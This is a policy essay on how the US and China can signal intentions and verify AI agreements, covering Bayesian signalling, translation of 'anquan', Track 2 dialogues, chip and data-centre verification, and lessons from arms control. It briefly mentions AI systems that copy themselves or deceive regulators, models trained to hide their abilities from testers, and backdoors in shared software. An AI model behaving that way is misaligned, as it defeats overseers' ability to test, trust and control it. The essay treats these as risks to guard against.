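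A promise about how notes will be used is harder to believe. One former American official told Vincent that somebody at every unofficial meeting surely had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and that this was fine because the Americans wanted to share information. That attitude suits discussions of purposes, but not of technical details that could help a rival build better systems.

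The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, suggest what happens without this groundwork. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a recorded conversation, Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic". He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the talks would achieve. Hass was not in government at the time, and the talks had other problems, but agreeing on an agenda beforehand would have required little of either side.

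### Why declarations persuade so little

Rivals can usually believe each other about an agenda, since neither gains by preparing for the wrong meeting, but declarations of peaceful purpose are harder to trust. James Fearon, an American political scientist, argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states know things about their own intentions that others do not, and have incentives to misrepresent them. A government will profess a commitment to safety whether it means it or hopes to race ahead while its rival slows down.

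Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much such a declaration is worth. Let s be the probability, before any evidence, that the other party is sincere. Let a be the probability that a sincere party would do what it has just done, and b the probability that an insincere one would. The revised probability is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

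If s is 0.5 and both kinds of party would certainly issue the declaration, a and b are both 1 and the result is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the declaration has changed nothing. The result is the same if each kind would issue it 70 per cent of the time, because only the ratio of a to b matters. If the other party instead does something that sincere parties do 80 per cent of the time and insincere ones 20 per cent, the result is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

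In the assurance game, testing was worthwhile for a navy only if it was at least two-thirds confident that its rival would test too. If sincere navies test and insincere ones rush, a single act of this kind raises an observer's confidence from 0.5 to 0.8, which is above that threshold. A more suspicious observer, who starts at 0.2, reaches only 0.5 and needs a second, independent act of the same kind to reach 0.8. If the rival had the chance to act and did not, the first observer's confidence falls from 0.5 to 0.2. That drop is unfair to a sincere government whose own legislature blocked the step, which is a reason to ask a rival privately what it can deliver before challenging it in public.

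An act of this kind works because it is a greater burden on an insincere party than on a sincere one. Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth 3 points to any navy. A press release is no burden, so both sincere and insincere navies issue one. Admitting foreign observers to a test range for a season is a burden of 1 point for a sincere navy, but 4 points for a navy that meant to skip the tests, because it must now either run them or let the observers see that it is not running them. The sincere navy gains 2 points overall from the visit, and the insincere one would lose 1. If the burden were 1 point for each, both would agree to the visit and the observers would learn nothing about their hosts' aims. In practice, some sincere governments cannot persuade their own generals to allow such a visit, and some insincere ones will put up with it for a larger prize later, which is why the example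 uses 80 and 20 per cent rather than 100 and 0.

Fearon later distinguished losses that a government bears at once, whatever happens ("sinking costs"), from losses that it bears only if it goes back on its word ("tying hands"). Declarations are still useful when they tie hands. A government that publicly promises to use a rival's accident reports only for safety loses nothing at first, but it gives allies, legislators and the rival a standard to hold it to, and it will suffer if it is caught using the reports in a targeting programme. A vague promise to "cooperate on AI safety" ties nobody's hands, because almost any conduct is consistent with it.

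Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, used the idea of costly signals in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) to explain how the Cold War ended. In his account, Western governments came to trust Gorbachev because he withdrew from Afghanistan, announced a cut of 500,000 troops and accepted a missile treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have been reluctant to do any of these things.

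The argument assumes that governments notice the signals that ought to matter. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, studied how Americans judged Soviet intentions and found that intelligence services relied mainly on evidence about the Soviet arsenal, while leaders relied on their own expectations and on vivid impressions, including those from face-to-face meetings. Leaders sometimes ignored costly signals. The values of a and b are therefore the observer's guesses, and two observers in the same government may guess differently. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner that applies the idea of costly signals to AI, also warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. It adds that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, so a government may have to reveal something it would rather protect in order to be believed.

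### One Chinese word for safety and security

A government has to understand the other side's declaration before it can weigh it, and translation can obscure the meaning. Engineers working in English distinguish safety from security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) cites a shorthand in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it was announcing a turn towards national security and criminal misuse, but the usual Chinese translation hides this change.

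Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, gives an engineering example of the confusion. The maker of a self-driving car claims to have dealt with every hazard it identified, but an attacker who bypasses the signature check on software updates could still alter how the car perceives the road. This security threat also invalidates the safety claim. A reviewer who sees only an "*anquan* problem" may ask for a longer list of hazards and never ask about the signatures. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word already used for guarding embassies and officials, for security. He would not rename existing laws and standards.

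Zhao stresses that Chinese researchers understand the difference and usually recover it from context. Diplomats who read a short joint statement in translation have less context. If a Chinese delegation proposes work on AI *anquan*, it may be thinking of runaway systems, foreign hackers or political stability. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a collection of expert and official statements, found that experts in the two countries seemed to share an understanding of some concrete dangers, but that Chinese standards for AI security call for suspending users who try to generate "illegal, unhealthy information". If an American negotiator agreed to promote "AI security", Beijing could cite the phrase in support of censorship. American vocabulary has also shifted, as the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety".

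The phrase "secure and controllable" raises the same difficulty. Xi Jinping applied it to AI in a speech in July 2026. Kimmel points out that such language can refer to protecting users, or to protecting domestic technology and national security against foreign threats, as it has in disputes over cybersecurity. To an engineer, a controllable system obeys its operator and stops when told, but an official buying computers for a ministry may mean a system whose parts no foreign government can cut off. Two governments could therefore endorse "secure and controllable AI" while one of them planned to remove the other's products from its market.

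A state can also define its terms so narrowly that it gives up nothing by making a promise. China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that the weapons of concern have several basic characteristics, including that humans cannot stop them once they have started and that they learn and evolve in use. A weapon that humans can stop falls outside that description, even if it picks its own targets. A Chinese declaration against lethal autonomous weapons therefore commits China to much less than an American reader might suppose.

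Diplomats often choose a vague word so that both sides can sign, and this does little harm in a communiqué whose main purpose is to keep the talks going. Kimmel's conclusion that an agreement carries little weight when the parties define its terms differently is therefore too strong as a general rule. Vagueness does more harm where somebody has to act on the word. If two governments set up a line for reporting "serious AI incidents", the officer on duty has to know whether an unexplained intrusion by a software agent is one.

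Outsiders can check stated aims to some extent by reading what each government tells its own people. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents in the original languages. It leaves out international declarations to focus on the priorities each country sets out for domestic audiences. A government has less reason to flatter a rival in its own regulations. The paper finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk it tracks except privacy. However, the researchers judged overlap through discussion rather than a formal measure of agreement, and the documents included company papers as well as laws. They had also collected the documents by April 2024, before Donald Trump rescinded the executive order that supplied much of the American position, so some of the evidence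 about American aims may be out of date.

### Writing the definitions down

According to Brookings (2025), participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue found early on that without shared definitions they could not precisely understand each other's views on critical questions. They therefore produced two parallel glossaries, one by American experts and the other by Chinese experts. This was sensible, because a single negotiated definition would have hidden the differences they wanted to find.

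The state-run newspaper China Daily nevertheless reported an American description of the result as a "shared glossary" and a common framework. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, described its use better in the same article. She said the point was to learn why the two sides define terms differently, which would show where their perceptions of risk diverge.

The work has been slow. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared on 30 August 2024, nearly five years after the dialogue began. It gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), starts with what counts as a weapon before turning to AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at the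 dialogue's twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them. At that pace the glossaries will always lag behind the technology, so they are more useful for settled military vocabulary than for newly released systems.

Jack Shanahan recalled that, in the talks Vincent described, the Americans and Chinese talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in print. On another occasion, when they discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked, perhaps jokingly, whether that meant one dead American. Without that discussion, the two delegations could easily have signed a sentence calling for "acceptable error rates" and never found out how much they disagreed.

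### What unofficial talks can bring out

A government cannot disclose an aim it has not yet formed. In 2019 neither the American nor the Chinese government had a settled position on most questions about military AI, so an official asked for one could only have refused to answer or improvised. Private experts can still say what their government is likely to want, what it fears and which agencies disagree. David Edelman, a former American official in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, says such talks explore ideas for policies rather than the policies themselves, and leave governments with "total deniability".

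The dialogue began in October 2019 and had run for 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). It met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. Members of both delegations have also published together, for example in a set of essays that includes one by Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Hass says that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others advanced the work a great deal. A government that judged such talks after one or two rounds could easily end them too soon.

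The talks Vincent described used role play to get past general principles. In one exercise, a weapon from "Green-Land" hits an aircraft from "Blue-Land" and kills the pilot, and Green-Land insists that its algorithm malfunctioned. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this. An apology would do little to convince Blue-Land, since a deliberate attacker would offer the same one. Years of documented safety testing would be more persuasive, because a state planning such an attack would have had little reason to do it. A former American official said that the exercise was an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would have to get into detail. There is no Chinese account to compare with his.

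The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists instead of retired officials and generals, and work more publicly. Siddiqui and colleagues report two statements that participants agreed on. The Ditchley Statement called for coordinated global action on AI risks, and the later Beijing Statement named technological "red lines", including systems that copy themselves without permission or deceive regulators. These statements show what leading scientists in China and the United States fear, but they are weaker evidence of what the two governments intend. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government, on average, than American participants do, which may limit what they can say. A Chinese signature on such a statement probably means that the authorities do not object to it, which is much weaker than a commitment.

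Guest and colleagues also advise organisers on how to make such talks candid. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Organisers might keep some names from the public, though probably not from governments, and might publish a summary so that each country knows the other's experts are worried too. Facilitators should be open about why they took the job, because a motive that emerges later damages trust. The source of funding matters too. The Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists together across the Iron Curtain from 1957, lost credibility in the United States because much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought biased towards communism.

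A good facilitator can also correct mistakes about aims that no document would reveal. Guest and colleagues retell a case from Peter Jones, an experienced organiser, in which each of two delegations believed that its own side's politics were messy and the other's orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. The deadlock broke once Jones pointed this out. For talks on AI, Guest and colleagues recommend conceptual subjects over technical ones, partly to avoid leaks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also favours conceptual subjects.

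### Whether the results reach governments

Before the Track 2 meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the American participants briefed Pentagon officials on their plans, and they were due to report back afterwards. One participant described a less formal route, in which former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The same person told Vincent that without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been among the seven results planned for the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023, because officials on both sides first had to become comfortable with the subject.

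That account is plausible, but it comes from someone with a reason to believe it, and other events in 2023 could also explain why AI was on the agenda. ChatGPT had drawn the attention of heads of government to AI, Henry Kissinger had discussed its risks with Xi in person, and both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks two weeks before the summit. The unofficial talks may have supplied a ready proposal when leaders wanted one, which would be useful but a smaller achievement than putting AI on the agenda.

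The best case for the dialogue's influence concerns nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's results. Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle later, in November 2024, which is consistent with influence. However, the United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the dialogue could have influenced only Beijing's decision, and no published Chinese record describes how Beijing made it. A commentary in China-US Focus says that unofficial dialogues laid "an important foundation" for official ones, but this is a general judgement.

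The Geneva meeting is evidence against the larger claims made for unofficial talks. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years, and the two governments still arrived with different agendas. Officials evidently still have to prepare their own talks, even when the unofficial ones are good. Having many dialogues does not guarantee influence either. Kimmel cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, of 12 dialogues between China and the West. His own small poll found that participants in these dialogues were more optimistic about official talks than former negotiators were.

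### Openness to a partner and openness to the public

Some scholars object that openness makes agreement harder. David Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) uses a game-theoretic model to compare public and private bargaining. Negotiators who know their constituents are watching have a reason to take an uncompromising line to prove their loyalty, even when a concession would serve those constituents better. This makes the talks more likely to break down.

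*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar result with a different model. Negotiators differ in how well they can tell what the other side will accept, and their employers do not know which of them are skilled at this. If employers can watch the whole process, the less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look better than they are. They are less tempted to do so if employers see only the final outcome.

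Evidence from the European Union suggests that negotiators also find ways to avoid publicity. *Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) examined three decades of meetings between national ministers in the Council of the EU. The ministers made increasing use of breaks in which nobody took minutes, especially lunch, and often used them to discuss controversial subjects. Their use of breaks varied with increases in formal transparency and with their worries about Eurosceptic opposition at home. If partners in a union negotiate off the record, rival governments facing criticism from their own hawks will probably do so too.

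However, private negotiations can harm those left out of them. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports an experiment in which competing players used private messages to strike back-room deals. Requiring them to communicate publicly led to more equal outcomes. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private consultations at the World Trade Organization, which are meant to help governments settle trade disputes, also let them strike deals that harm countries not taking part. An American–Chinese bargain over who may obtain powerful models could similarly harm everyone else.

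These findings are about openness to an outside audience. They do not show that a government gains by hiding its purpose from the government it is negotiating with. A delegation can tell its counterpart exactly what it wants, what it won't discuss and how it will use the notes, while telling the press nothing until the meeting ends.

The separation weakens the effect of tying hands, which depends on an audience, because a promise that only the rival has heard is easy to deny later. Governments can recover some of that effect by publishing the purpose of the talks and the list of excluded subjects while keeping offers and concessions private. This would show legislators that the talks are not a secret negotiation over, say, Taiwan, without exposing each concession to attack as it is made. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, went further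 and invited journalists, so that nobody could dismiss its recommendations as the work of a secretive meeting. But his scientists were not bargaining on behalf of rival states, and a diplomat with a concession to offer would probably have waited to do so in private.

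## Openness about capabilities and its cost

A navy can tell a rival what it wants from talks without weakening its fleet. It takes a much larger risk if it reveals what its uncrewed ships can do, where they are weak and how its engineers built them. But an agreement to limit those ships is of little use unless each navy can check that the other is complying, and most ways of checking expose some of that information.

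### The trade-off in monitoring

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rival states seldom agree to limit arms. Arming is expensive, so two rivals could both save money by agreeing on the outcome that an arms race would produce and skipping the race. The usual explanation for why they seldom do so is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse to dispel that fear by letting the other side's inspectors look wherever they like.

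Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. The watching state offers concessions in exchange for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating. It may also respond by arming itself or going to war. A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons suited to the weaknesses it has seen. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even if both governments would prefer one.

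In this model, distrust alone does not rule out an agreement. If inspections could reveal cheating and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. Let x be the share of its sites and records that a state opens to inspectors, and d the probability that they catch it if it cheats. A state that cheats gains 6 points if it is not caught and loses 4 if it is, so its average gain is 6(1 − d) − 4d, or 6 − 10d. That average falls to zero when d reaches 0.6. The inspecting state gains 5 points from keeping the deal and 6x from exploiting what its inspectors have seen. It will keep the deal as long as 6x is no more than 5, so x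 can be at most about 0.83.

| Illustrative case | Chance of detection | Value of exploiting what inspectors see | Least openness that deters cheating | Most openness that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, distinctive weapon | x | 6x | 60% | 83% |
| Weapon that is easy to hide | 0.75x | 6x | 80% | 83% |
| Easy to hide, and kept beside other secrets | 0.75x | 10x | 80% | 50% |

The two governments have a comfortable range of openness levels to bargain over in the first case and almost none in the second, while in the third no level works. A larger gain from cheating also narrows the range. If undetected cheating gained 16 points instead of 6, d would have to reach 0.8, and even with the large weapon only openness levels between 80 and 83 per cent would work.

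### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so the United States had little confidence in what its own intelligence could find. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

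Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. The United States and the Soviet Union later limited long-range missiles in SALT I, which each side monitored with its own satellites. They accepted inspectors in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, once both thought inspections would reveal less.

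The three races account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Domestic politics and hostility also contributed, and Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, not at random. Their basic model also lets only one side arm, although they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can. A more serious gap for AI is that inspectors in the model sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. An inspector who finds a large computer running an unidentified program could easily make that mistake.

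### Why AI narrows the range

Software is easy to hide because it is easy to copy. A state that deletes a targeting program in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere, whereas scrapping a missile in front of them leaves it with one missile fewer, and a replacement takes months or years.

Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. The same model may help a shipping company plan routes and a general plan supply lines. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine this problem across weapons technologies and argue that arms control depends on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the rest of the economy. If the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply embedded, inspectors have to look closely at many places, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. Both conditions apply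 to AI about as much as to any technology.

The secrets at risk are unusually valuable. Measuring a missile does not give an inspector the missile, but someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model and has most of what its developer paid for. Training methods are nearly as sensitive, since a rival can apply a good idea to its own systems after hearing it once. In the illustration, the value of these secrets increases the gain from exploiting what inspectors see, and so lowers the level of openness that is safe.

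AI inspectors have no equivalent of a detector that was used under the INF Treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked alike from the outside but carried different warheads. The treaty banned only one of them, so engineers built a device that told them apart by their neutron emissions. Anyone with the right training could check the reading, and it disclosed little else about the warhead. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Research into the internal workings of neural networks has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept. AI also develops faster than treaty negotiations usually proceed.

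Fujimoto and Benz are right about a model's behaviour, but they overstate the contrast between physical weapons and digital AI. The largest models depend on chips and buildings, which inspectors can count, and on electricity, which they can measure.

### Chips, data centres and inspected evaluations

A developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and it usually keeps them in data centres whose large power connections and rows of cooling equipment are visible from above. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images and public documents. A limit on the number or size of such sites might therefore work without inspectors, as the warship treaties did. However, satellites cannot show what the chips are computing, and the limit would become less effective as developers learned to get the same performance from fewer chips.

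Chips might report their own identity, location and use. Recent data-centre chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, can already produce a signed statement that identifies the chip and confirms that nobody has altered its basic software. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also built software that lets customers confirm which country their chips are in. A chip that reliably records how much computation went into a training run, in a form that a hostile government holding the chip could not falsify, is still only a proposal. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* calls methods for verifying the use of computing hardware "nascent" and suggests spot checks on chip shipments as a fallback in case someone tampers with the hardware.

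Such a device also has to be acceptable to the country it monitors. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American legislators proposed mandatory location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials may regard a feature that American officials see as verification as a tool for espionage, particularly if an American company designed it without Chinese engineers.

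In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could catch some of what another missed. The layers include security features inside chips, separate monitoring equipment attached to them, and methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They expect that states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but note that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested.

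A government could also let outsiders test a model without giving them a copy. The testers would send questions to a sealed computer and see only the answers, or only a score, while the developer would not see the questions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* reports early demonstrations of test environments that keep the test data private. The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an OpenAI model before its release in 2024, but they were allies working with a willing company. Two rivals would also have to establish that the model being tested was the one in use, and that nobody had trained it to hide its abilities from testers.

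In all these designs, a monitor should confirm a particular claim and reveal nothing more. The Open Skies Treaty did this by allowing only certified cameras of a fixed resolution. For AI, an inspector might ask a developer to prove that it trained a model on a declared dataset, which is a narrower request than asking what the model was trained on. In the illustration, suppose that a sealed monitor cut the value of exploiting what inspectors see from 10x to 5x. The watching state would then have no reason to break the deal even at complete openness, and any level of openness of 80 per cent or above would work for the weapon that is easy to hide. Engineers have yet to show that a real monitor would leak so little.

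### Four risks of working together on safety

Rivals might also cooperate on safety research without inspecting each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies four risks. Joint work may improve the most advanced systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities. It may help the side that is behind catch up. It may expose secrets outside AI; for example, researchers need to know how a power grid works to estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to it. And a partner may use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will run.

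| Area of joint work | Why the risk may be low | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They mostly confirm claims that a state has already made | Inspectors may learn how a data centre is protected, and a partner may build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | They write down what both sides already know | States may shape a standard to favour their own companies |
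| Shared infrastructure | General testing software reveals little about national systems | A partner may misuse shared computers or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased content involve few secrets | Techniques that draw out a model's dangerous abilities can also improve them |

The paper rates verification methods and protocols as easier subjects than shared infrastructure and evaluations, though it does not advise rivals to avoid the harder ones. It bases these ratings on argument and does not measure any leaks. It also leaves the benefits for later research, which matters because low-risk subjects may also bring little benefit. For example, a protocol that gives away nothing because it records only what both sides already know may have no effect.

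The case for joint work on verification methods is stronger, because a state is more likely to trust a monitor that its own engineers helped to design. The United States and the Soviet Union did such work in 1988, when each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. This helped to settle how they would check a limit on the size of underground tests. For AI, the paper suggests developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. These steps protect the design stage, but the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe applies again once inspectors carry the finished device into a data centre.

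### Subjects that leak little

RAND explains why safety research often helps a rival build better systems. Developers use human feedback to train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the same method can train them to follow a government's ideology. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can also be used as training material. Research into how neural networks work has occasionally suggested more efficient designs, which are most useful to developers who are short of chips, as China's are. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover much of this anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

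It therefore prefers subjects such as risk-management frameworks, "red lines" for AI systems, and incident reporting. The Americans might learn more about incident reporting than they would teach. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a scheme should work.

IAPS has a longer list of topics for unofficial talks. It includes lessons from national regulation, which risks need international action, and how to keep dangerous systems from spreading to other countries. It also includes a few technical topics, such as how AI systems from different developers can interact safely and how to detect abnormal behavior in a system. Safe interaction is a good topic for rivals because neither country can ensure it alone if the systems come from both.

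Even these subjects can reveal information about capabilities. If a participant mentions that a developer has begun testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, listeners may infer that the models are getting close to doing so. A sudden tightening of safeguards may suggest a jump in ability, and if a delegation talks mostly about cyberattacks, listeners may suspect it has seen evidence of that risk at home. These inferences can influence a rival's plans even if they are wrong. IAPS proposes keeping to public information, but concedes that many of these discussions would be more useful if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems.

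It is less clear that revealing how advanced one's systems are would intensify a race. IAPS cites one formal model in which more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, and another in which it does so only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A government that overestimates its rival might even relax on learning the truth. The military reasons for secrecy are stronger, because a rival that knows where a system fails can target that weakness.

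### Sharing nuclear locks and safety methods

The United States has sometimes judged that making a rival's weapons safer justified disclosing a secret. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. Officials could explain the basic idea without revealing how a warhead worked.

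Washington was less willing to share the technology with China and Pakistan. RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts. American officials also feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them, which could have made an accidental war more likely overall. Imbrie and Kania have a similar worry about reliable military AI.

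American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in 1994 on protecting and tracking nuclear material. The exchange ended in 1999, after a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during part of the exchange, rejects the common American view that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). He credits cooperation with helping China develop a modern nuclear regulator and better security for its nuclear materials.

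Hecker helped carry out the policy he defends, but the dates support part of his case. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, five years before scientific visits between the two countries resumed, so it cannot have learned to make one from the exchanges. This does not settle the 1999 charge, which concerned smaller, more modern warheads.

His history also shows secrets passing from China to the United States, a possibility few critics of cooperation consider. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of Los Alamos, made a friendly visit to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen after leaving the laboratory. He walked through the tunnels, asked for rock samples and took them home for his former colleagues to analyse. The rock at a test site affects how strongly an explosion shakes distant instruments, so the samples could help Americans estimate the size of Chinese tests from abroad.

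Official cooperation on nuclear security revived for a time, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit concerned with nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed the official work. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

### Intentions before capabilities

Chinese officials have long argued that the weaker of two nuclear powers should not have to disclose its capabilities first. For decades China had a small arsenal, and its safety depended on an enemy's doubt about how many missiles it had and where they were. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013), describes this doubt as the basis of China's deterrent, since no attacker could be sure of destroying every missile in a first strike. Full disclosure would weaken China far more than it would weaken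 the United States. Chinese diplomats therefore ask states to be open about their intentions before their capabilities. They point to China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and ask the United States to do the same.

American officials reply that intentions can change overnight and that a pledge is easy to make. A weaker state's request for patience does little to reassure its rival if it is using the time to build up its forces. American suspicion grew in 2021, when researchers found large fields of new missile silos in commercial satellite images of western China. The Pentagon's estimate of Chinese warheads rose from just over 200 in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, and Beijing did not explain the increase.

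The Chinese argument correctly describes the danger to the weaker side, and it supports discussing intentions first in early talks. It cannot support a limit on weapons, because nobody can verify compliance with a limit by reading a policy statement. AI also changes who has the most to lose from openness. A large nuclear power can frighten its enemies more by revealing the size of its arsenal, but a leading AI developer that reveals its methods may lose its lead. The United States, whose developers have been ahead for most of the past decade, therefore has its own reasons to prefer discussing intentions.

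### Limits on behaviour

States can avoid part of the problem by regulating what a weapon does instead of what it contains. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point to the international ban on blinding lasers, which has held so far. It prohibits the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently instead of limiting laser power, which would have required inspectors to examine the equipment. States could likewise regulate how an autonomous system behaves, or features that outsiders can observe, such as its size. If two navies agreed to keep their uncrewed ships a mile away from crewed ones, each could check compliance by radar.

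Such rules depend on the threat of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that a breach of the laws of war by one side nearly always led to breaches by the other. This makes accidental breaches dangerous. Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940, German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint ended. An autonomous ship that misinterpreted its instructions could set off a similar exchange.

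The wording of a ban also affects how well it works. Before 1914 the European powers had banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and Germany kept to the letter of the ban at Ypres in 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters. Simple, complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. But a complete ban is hardest to get for the weapons that armies value most.

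The main US–China experiment with a rule of this kind concerned cyber theft. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying on governments. Neither side had to list its hackers, disclose its tools or admit inspectors. The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it believed only China had to change its behaviour. Washington had put pressure on China beforehand by charging five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and by threatening sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

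In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye reported that active intrusions by 72 groups it believed to be based in China had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the summit, starting the next day.

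Some of the decline may have been a change of method. As work moved from military units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, the hackers became more selective and harder to detect, and a company counting only the intrusions it found would mistake this for restraint. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement. The Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers that December, and Beijing denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China also had less to lose by ignoring the pledge.

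The pledge probably reinforced a decline already under way, and its effect seems to have lasted about two years. The result was modest, but neither side had to expose its capabilities to achieve it. Detecting violations was the weak point, because investigators had to find an intrusion, trace it to the Chinese state and then show that a company had benefited.

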